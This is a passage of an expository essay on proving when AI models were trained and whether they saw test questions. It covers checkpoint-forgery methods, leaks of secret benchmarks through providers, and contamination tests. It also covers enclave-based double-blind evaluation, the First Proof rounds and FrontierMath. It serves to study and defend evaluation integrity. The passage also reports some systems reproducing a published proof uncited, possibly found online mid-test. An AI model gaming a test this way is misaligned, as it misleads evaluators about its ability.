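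Data commitments require the owner to hash the data for every step before submitting the proof, so a forger can't wait to see which steps the verifier picks and then construct suitable data for those steps alone. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for them. Fang and colleagues also want the proof stamped or published in a ledger on submission, so that a thief can't present a copy as his own. The earlier date protects the owner against a thief who submits a copy later, but it doesn't establish an earliest possible date for the run.

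#### Checking the training data

A developer who wants to misdate its own training run is a more dangerous forger than a thief, because it has the real checkpoints, the data and a data centre. A thief gains only if forging takes less computation than training. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, a "Proof-of-Training-Data" that should hold against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. They describe their tests as a first proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure.

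The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed, confirms the starting weights and the order of the data, and then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly produced it. The test relies on a quirk of language models, which for a while remember the text they have just processed better than other text. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

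M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss is higher when the model predicts a text badly. In an honest run, M tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model processed d. Testing 1% of the data this way costs about 1.3% as much as the training. The verifier then retrains any stretch that looks suspicious, and a few others picked at random.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. In one simulated forgery, similar to the trick with January's weights, they presented the first nine checkpoints of one run and the later checkpoints of another as a single run. The weights jumped at the join, and the model after it had no memory of the data before it. A forger can hide the jump by filling the gap with averages of the two models, but these invented checkpoints failed the memory test.

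The developer could also search for a new seed from which honest training ends at the old weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number of attempts. Swapping units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. A layer of only ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument fails for very simple models, such as linear regression, where every start leads to the same result. For large networks, it depends on assumptions that Choi and colleagues left for future work.

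Their tests have larger gaps elsewhere:

- The memory test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining can reveal it, but a forger who adds a modest amount in a few places will probably escape.
- The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because those outputs don't exist in advance and the developer can't hash them. Developers now use this method in post-training, so the scheme would leave out part of how they make a current model.
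- The verifier has to see the weights, the code and the data, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. A developer might agree to this for a government inspector, but hardly for every testing institute.

#### The state of the field in 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to show anyone the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning. If such a proof covered a training run from scratch, with a pulse in its seed, it would show that the run began after the pulse and that the tested weights came from that run.

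These proofs are still slow. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and the largest models are many thousands of times larger. They also mention a 2026 proposal for the most advanced models, which they describe as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Liu and Sharma's own system is much faster because it rechecks only a sample of the steps. A program on the developer's computers writes a signed hash chain during training. The first record contains a timestamp, a random value used only once and a hash of the starting weights. Each later record contains fingerprints of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The program signs each record with a new key and then discards the key, so nobody can steal it later and rewrite the records.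 The program decides whether to repeat a step using a value calculated from the records, which the developer can't know until it has committed to the step's result.

In tests with up to 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. Liu and Sharma call the system the first of its kind with a practical overhead at that scale. It detects undeclared data much more reliably than the memory test does. A verifier can also search the records for the exact wording of a test question, but that search would miss a paraphrase, which would have different fingerprints.

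Their website receives the records while the training is still running, which helps with dating because an outsider can note when each one arrives. A verifier who wanted an earliest date could supply a fresh pulse as the random value and require the starting weights to be generated from it. Without the second requirement, the first record could contain a new pulse next to a hash of old weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the starting weights, so the verifier could easily check this.

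Old weights could still enter later in the run. In the main tests, the system repeated 1% of the training steps. If a developer spreads undeclared data over 500 steps, the chance that the system repeats none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But replacing the new weights with January's takes only one false step, which would apparently go undetected 99 times in 100. To catch that replacement, a verifier would also have to compare checkpoints for sudden jumps, as Choi and colleagues do.

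The fast version also requires trust in the program that writes the records. It runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy it, alter it or imitate its signatures. They protect it by making its code very hard to decipher. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption but would be slower.

### Cutoffs, later tuning and hosted models

Testers who can't see the training records generally rely on the developer's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. A cutoff may apply only to pretraining, and human ratings of the model's answers, collected later for tuning, can add a little newer information.

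Paleka and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 version had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and, when asked, denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that they had met on November 15. The two governments did not announce the meeting until November 8. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the model was trained on data from after October, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit that month and the model might have guessed the date.

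Some developers give no cutoff. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) lists cutoffs for the 12 open models it tested, but four Qwen3 models have none, and the date for two Gemma 3 models comes from an outside website. The two sizes of Llama 3 have cutoffs nine months apart, so a tester can't assume that one date covers a whole family.

Asking a model for its training cutoff isn't a reliable way to establish the date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from what models know, notes that a model may state a date that is too early and also invent events from long after its training. Several models in that study had more than one partial cutoff, perhaps because each stage of training used data from a different period.

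Even an accurate cutoff doesn't help the institute much, because it marks when data collection ended, not when training started. Given its January cutoff and June release, Claude Fable 5 could have started pretraining in February, before the institute's March 1 stamp, or in April, after it.

The stage of training also matters. If the developer pretrained a base model in January and February and tuned it from April to June, the set is older than the tuning but not the pretraining. Before writing its questions, the institute may have tested the base model or the developer's previous model, which has been public for a year. If the new model shares the earlier model's weaknesses, the questions could target them even though the set is older than the tuned version.

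If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the tester can't see which weights produce the answers. The developer may have stamped one set of weights in July and be using another in September. Cruz and Aji warn that a hosted model can change during a test and that the service may pass some requests to undisclosed components, sometimes unintentionally. They suggest repeating a few questions. If the service converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and 0.75% the second, the tester should investigate. But repeating questions won't reveal a change that doesn't affect those answers.

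Paleka and colleagues are less worried, because the vast majority of providers don't change a model's weights after releasing it under a version name. For such models, they regard the release date as the latest possible date for anything the weights contain. *LLMLagBench* treats release dates as firm for models with public weights and as less reliable for hosted ones. Its greater caution seems right for a test with consequences, since users have only the provider's word that the weights behind a version name haven't changed. The signed replies from secure hardware described earlier would be better evidence.

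### Freezing the model first

A stamp is more useful in the reverse order. If the developer stamps the weights on July 1 and the institute writes its questions in August, the developer can't have trained those weights on the questions. The stamp establishes the latest date the weights could have been finished, which is the date needed for the model. The difficulty is now to show that the questions didn't already exist on July 1.

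This is easy for some tests. Paleka and colleagues consider the gold standard for testing forecasts to be asking a model about events that haven't happened yet and scoring its answers once they have. The age of the questions doesn't matter, because the correct answers don't exist yet. If the tester stamps the model's forecasts before the results come in, the stamp can later prove that the model didn't make them afterwards. But the results may take months or years, and the method doesn't work for most safety questions, such as whether a model will help to plan a cyberattack.

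For other tests, a beacon can determine part of each question, or the testers can keep the questions secret until the model is frozen. In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed an exam that takes the second approach, the LLM Olympiad, which would be held regularly and modelled on the international school olympiads. The organisers would announce the rules, the scoring policy and the limits on time and length, but not the tasks or even the kinds of task. They would run every frozen model with the same software and then publish the tasks and the code.

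A developer could submit its model as a software package that the organisers run themselves, with a hash of the package in the published record of the run. Or it could provide access to a hosted model and promise not to update it during the test. Cruz and Aji would report the hosted models separately, as a lower grade of evidence, because the organisers can't verify the promise.

The organisers would publish the hash of the sealed tasks before the evaluation. Publishing it before the first submission arrives would be better still, because that would show they hadn't written the tasks with a particular entry in mind.

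However, the sealed tasks would not be newer than the models. In the suggested timetable, a committee collects and seals the tasks over eight to ten weeks, then invites submissions for another four to six weeks, during which developers could still train their models. A hash can't show whether a committee member shared the tasks with a friend at one of the companies. Cruz and Aji rely on ordinary precautions against this. Few people would have access, and task writers normally couldn't enter a model in the same round. They describe a good result as stronger evidence than a public ranking, but not as proof that the model had no exposure to the tasks.

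Cruz and Aji propose the Olympiad but report no trial of it. They suggest a first event with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 items each.

Which order is better depends on whom the reader distrusts. If a company publishes its model's score on its own safety test, readers may suspect that it chose questions the model handles well. An early stamp addresses that suspicion if the training run really began later. If the test comes from an independent institute, readers are more likely to worry that the developer trained on it, so the model should be frozen first. One date can't address both worries because any test that exists before training begins is, as Cruz and Aji point out, "potentially exposed". As Angulo and colleagues describe, even a model that was frozen first can look up the answers during the test if it has internet access, however new the questions are.

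An institute that wants some protection against both could stamp 250 of its questions before the training and write the other 250 after the developer has stamped the weights. A much higher score on the older questions might mean that they had leaked, or that the newer ones were harder. For a model that gets about half of the questions right, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of less than nine points could easily be chance.

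## Why an earlier date does not show that the model never saw the test

The institute can't have written its 250 older questions around the new model, but the developer could have trained the model on them.

If the institute calls those questions held-out, it is claiming that nobody passed them on between March and the end of training. A time-stamp can't support that claim, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. The certificate is the same whether only the author has read the file or 10,000 people have downloaded it. The institute could also stamp a log of everyone who opened the file, but the log wouldn't record an employee photographing the screen.

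### How secret questions get out

Web crawlers copy published questions, but unpublished questions can also leak when they are used in a test. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the tester has to send it the questions in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging promises may fail to keep such questions out of later training data, so the questions used to test last year's model may help train this year's. Even if the developer's logs don't contain the right answers, the developer can pay experts to write them.

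Some providers offer zero data retention. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, defines this as no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing, with an exception for child sexual abuse material. The tester usually has to trust the provider to follow this policy.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) checked such promises for the security firm Dragos by putting canary tokens into two million prompts. A canary token is bait, such as a web address or password that appears nowhere else, so any use of it shows that somebody has read the prompt. Moore found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and providers that had ignored zero-retention settings.

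A request may pass through several companies before it reaches the model, and each of them may be able to read it. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) describes tests that used bait addresses and ran from July to November 2026. In one case involving MiniMax models, somebody opened the bait addresses 40 to 130 hours after the requests. The provider Novita admitted that from May 28 to November 11 it had forwarded requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them.

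OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the connection points for particular models. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of these removals were precautions, and the tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Canary tokens detect only people who open the links, so the tests would have missed a company that added the prompts to its training data without doing so.

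Safety questions are especially hard to keep out of logs because they resemble the requests that developers watch for. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI was testing in August. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the prompts. An institute that asks 500 questions about weapons and cyberattacks would probably set off such warnings.

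People can leak questions too. Writers, reviewers and the auditor in a scheme such as TRUCE all have to see some of them. Suppose 30 people have access and each has a 1% chance of leaking a copy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

Even if nobody leaked a question, the model may also have read the material behind it, such as a published report on which the institute based the question. Paraphrases of test questions are similarly hard to exclude from the training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model, and the usual search for matching text did not catch the reworded questions.

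### Three rounds of First Proof

The First Proof project has tried to close several of these routes. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which its author had never posted online or presented in public. The mathematicians put encrypted answers on the project's website and released the readable versions on February 13, about a week after the questions. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions on any AI system.

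The encryption kept people from copying the answers during that week. It also worked as a commitment, because anyone who saved the encrypted file at the start could later confirm that the mathematicians hadn't adapted their answers to the AI systems' output, provided that the file could be decrypted in only one way. The encryption did not show where the questions had been before February.

Some of the questions had been on Google's and OpenAI's servers, because Abouzaid and colleagues had tried about 20 candidates on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They turned off the option to share data for training, but knew that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. As they read the terms, OpenAI could keep a conversation longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep one for up to three years if its human reviewers had seen it.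 Even secure encryption of the answers would not have kept the questions out of these logs.

There is no sign that either company trained on them. But the February round wasn't restricted to finished models. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had prompted "versions of the model along training" and sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies. Outsiders couldn't check what else went into a model that was still changing. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls the companies' internal efforts in that round opaque and notes that they did far better than the public models.

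#### The second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers tightened the rules for the next ten problems. Before a problem was released, contributors could not discuss it with any AI system, except with zero data retention. They also promised not to work for AI companies from March to September.

The problems still had to be tested on existing models, because easy problems would have been useless. In late April the contributors sent them through OpenRouter, with zero data retention, to several versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Opus 4.7. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that First Proof eventually used. The contributors left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because OpenAI did not offer it with zero retention. This protected the problems, but it meant the organisers did not know whether one of the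 strongest models could already solve them.

Moore's results show that a zero-retention setting can fail without the customer noticing. But nothing links his findings to these queries. His tests began in July, and the failures that providers have described concern other companies' models.

First Proof ran the final tests itself between May 28 and June 1. It accepted only models that the public could use by May 28, either directly or through a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times and checks their work. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. The organisers published everything on June 10. A secret is easier to keep for a short time, and a leak after the tests ended could not affect the scores.

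By my count, about 30 people had still seen at least one problem before the tests: 17 contributors, four organisers and a referee for each human solution. Nature wrote that the problems "did not appear in the training data". That is very probably right, but the evidence is that these people kept quiet, the providers kept their promises, and public models rarely change within a few weeks.

The round also showed that a method for solving an unseen problem can already be in print. Three systems solved Problem 2, a question in discrete geometry, by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem. Several solutions followed his earlier paper almost line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The systems had internet access, so they may have found the paper during the test rather than in their training data. The organisers had discarded two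 other candidate problems because their answers followed too easily from the literature.

After publication, the problems could no longer serve as an unseen test. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe later running their own system on the same ten problems. They recorded a pass on all ten, one of them for a partial result. The four official entrants had together solved seven, but the two numbers aren't comparable because an AI verifier judged the later proofs and expert referees judged the official ones. Even with identical grading, readers would need to know whether the later system had seen the human solutions, which had been online since June 10.

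#### The third round

In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with longer proofs of up to 12 pages. It again ran the tests itself, and it introduced negative marks for wrong answers. According to First Proof (2026), the best harness solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), which sets out the timetable and the rules, doesn't mention zero retention.

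For the first time, one entrant used an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which anyone can download. This matters for secrecy because the entrant's team ran the model itself and didn't have to send the problems through the developer's servers. Anyone who saved the weights in the summer could also show that the weights were older than the October test.

Of the five systems, the open-weight one therefore has the best evidence that its model hadn't trained on the problems, and it solved none of them. The referees found it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025, which is enough to explain its score. The result therefore doesn't show that the other systems had seen the problems.

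### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult maths problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, as Abouzaid and colleagues also note, has access to some of the problems and their solutions. People sometimes cite FrontierMath as a case in which a developer trained on a secret test, but the known facts don't show that OpenAI did so.

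Epoch made the funding public in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its model o3. The following month, Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but not a separate held-out set. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally with Epoch not to use the material for training.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from test questions without training on them, for example by comparing several versions of a model on them and releasing the best. The problems could still be called "unpublished" in that case, because the word describes what the public has seen, not what the developer has. A stamp from 2024 would have proved that the problems existed before o3's release, which nobody disputed. Scores on the part that OpenAI never received are much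 better evidence.

### Signs of contamination in a model

If testers can't prove that a test stayed secret, they can look for traces of its questions in the model. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. They also cite a 2026 study in which contamination raised scores more when there was more of it and when the model was larger.

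#### Scores before and after the cutoff

If a model has memorised old questions, it should do worse on questions that appeared after its training cutoff. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In a more careful study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues found that the more often an older problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, the more likely GPT-4 was to solve it. This relation didn't hold for newer problems.

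*Test of Time* (2025) challenges the method. It used an AI pipeline to turn research papers into 1,643 questions that require several steps of reasoning. The papers spanned 26 months, before and after the tested models' cutoffs, and scores did not drop significantly after the cutoffs. Earlier studies had taken their questions directly from public sources. So whether a drop appears seems to depend on how the questions were made, and a model can have read a paper without doing better on a question an AI system derived from it.

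Therefore, neither steady scores across a model's training cutoff nor a drop after it proves whether the model saw the test. A drop may occur because the newer questions are harder, as with Li and Ding's circuit diagrams, and outsiders can't verify the cutoff.

#### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's makers put in every file. It has the same name as Moore's tokens but a different purpose. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can still reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of the files.

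BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, popularised the practice. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

Canaries work best against accidental training on a test. A developer who wants to cheat can delete the string and keep the questions, and somebody who copies the questions into a blog post will probably leave it out, so a model's failure to recite the string is only weak evidence that it never saw the test. A model that can recite a famous canary may have learned it from a web page about canaries.

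#### Private rephrasings

Language models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data. The probability of a single question reveals little, though, since an ordinary sentence may also get a high probability without having been in the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most methods for detecting training data this way barely beat guessing.

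Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) avoid much of this difficulty in *STAMP Your Content*. Despite its name, their method does not involve time-stamps. An AI model rewrites each test item several times. Each version carries its own watermark, a faint pattern in word choice that depends on a secret key. The owner publishes one version of each item and keeps the others private. A model that has never seen the set should not favor the published versions.

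The owner then averages the preference over all the items. If d is the mean difference in the model's score for the published and private versions, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of items, the test statistic is

t = d / (s / √n).

If the average preference is only a tenth of the standard deviation, t is 1 with 100 items, which could easily be chance, and about 4.5 with 2,000 items, which almost certainly isn't. Rastogi and colleagues could detect four benchmarks that each appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it.

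The test needs the model's probabilities, which many hosted services don't reveal. It also detects only training on the published versions. If an employee also leaked the private versions, the difference could disappear.

#### Probing the activations

A tester with access to a model's weights can look at its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the text was in the model's training data (*Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, 2024).

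The probe has to be trained on texts that the tester knows the model has or hasn't seen. If all the unseen texts are also more recent, the probe may learn to recognise recent topics instead of unseen text.

Even a good probe has a detection floor, an amount of leakage below which it can't distinguish a leak from its own errors. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions. In a clean set of 500, it will raise about 25 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about five. If it detects every leaked question, a leak of fewer than ten can't be distinguished from this variation. If it detects only half of them, the floor rises to about 22. A clean result would then not rule out a leak of 20 questions, which could raise the score of a model that would otherwise get half the questions right by up to two percentage points.

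### Fixing the comparison in advance

All these methods let a tester choose the comparison after looking at the model. An institute that wanted to accuse a developer could try 1,000 strings, find one to which the model happens to assign a high probability, and present it as the canary. A developer could also object that the institute had made its private questions harder than the public ones. Time-stamps can settle both disputes if the institute prepares for them before it releases anything.

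For canaries, the institute would generate 1,000 random strings, hash each with its own salt and stamp the list. A later pulse from a randomness beacon would pick the one string that goes into the published files. When the new model comes out, a tester measures the probability that it assigns to all 1,000. If the model never saw the files, the published string is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it ranks r-th or better is

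p = r / 1,000,

so first place would happen by luck only once in 1,000 times. The institute then opens the list, and anybody can repeat the calculation. As in NoCherry, the order of stamp and pulse keeps the institute from picking a favourite. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of ranking in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) to measure what models memorise, though without stamps or beacons.

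The order of the questions can serve the same purpose. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compare the probability a model gives to a test file in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled copies. A model that has seen the file should give the published order a higher probability. If a pulse determined that order, nobody can say that the institute chose one that reads more naturally.

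If the institute can see only a hosted model's answers, it can use a twin set. It writes 1,000 questions, stamps a tree of their salted hashes, and uses a pulse to divide them into two sets of 500. It publishes one set and keeps the other secret. If the model later scores much higher on the public set, the most likely explanation is that it learned those questions.

Scale AI tried something similar in 2024 without the random split. Its researchers wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K and reported the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. But a critic can argue that the new problems were slightly harder. With a random split, any difference in difficulty is due to chance, and it is easy to calculate how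 large a difference chance is likely to produce.

With 500 questions in each half instead of 250, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 4.5 to 3.2 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right, so only a gap of more than about six points would be convincing. If the model has learned some of the public questions and now always gets them right, each one raises its expected score by half a question. It would have to learn about 62 of the 500 to produce a gap of that size on average, and even then the measured gap would be too small to be convincing about half of the time. The method can detect a model that has learned a large part of a benchmark, but not one that has learned only a few questions from a blog.

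The stamp shows that the institute fixed the 1,000 questions before the split, but not that the secret half stayed secret. If a reviewer leaked the whole file before the split, the model would do equally well on both halves, and the comparison would not reveal the leak. A more predictable problem is that the secret half is safe only until the institute uses it, because getting a score from a hosted model requires sending those 500 questions to the developer.

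### Hiding the test and the model from each other

Trask and colleagues present a way around this in *Double Blind Evals*, a paper from Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several testing organisations. The test's owner sends the questions and the developer sends the model's weights to a secure enclave, so neither sees the other's material. Schnabl and colleagues used the same kind of protected hardware for their signed audits.

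The procedure has five main steps:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of all the software running on it. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the questions and the scoring code, all through encrypted connections.
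4. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whichever parties they agreed on, and shuts down.

The code under review may contain trade secrets, so the scheme lets each party black out some passages. The enclave guarantees that the hidden passages call only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. The tester can then be confident that the model's code won't send out the questions, even without knowing how the model works.

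In the main pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own secret questions about harmful content.

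An earlier trial in 2024, with the British AI safety institute and Anthropic, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of data. Trask and colleagues believe theirs is the first test to protect both a company's own advanced model and another organisation's closed benchmark. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and they consider legal agreements and code review the bigger obstacle now. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model from 2025 that fitted on a single graphics processor, and they leave models that need many processors to future work.

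The scheme still requires a good deal of trust, because it assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against the users. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions also operated the machine that held them. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

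AVERI could not inspect everything either. It knowingly accepted that some of Google's private code would be neither reviewed nor on the approved list, because replacing all of that code with open components would have taken too much work. Outsiders also can't check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Using an independent cloud provider would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but Google would then have to trust that provider with its weights.

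A secret half tested in this way stays secret, so the institute can use it again for the next model. A signed result like those of Schnabl and colleagues could also link the score to the March stamp. But the enclave protects the questions only once they are inside it. Outside suppliers wrote the AILuminate questions under strict non-disclosure agreements, and no hardware can detect whether one of them kept a copy.
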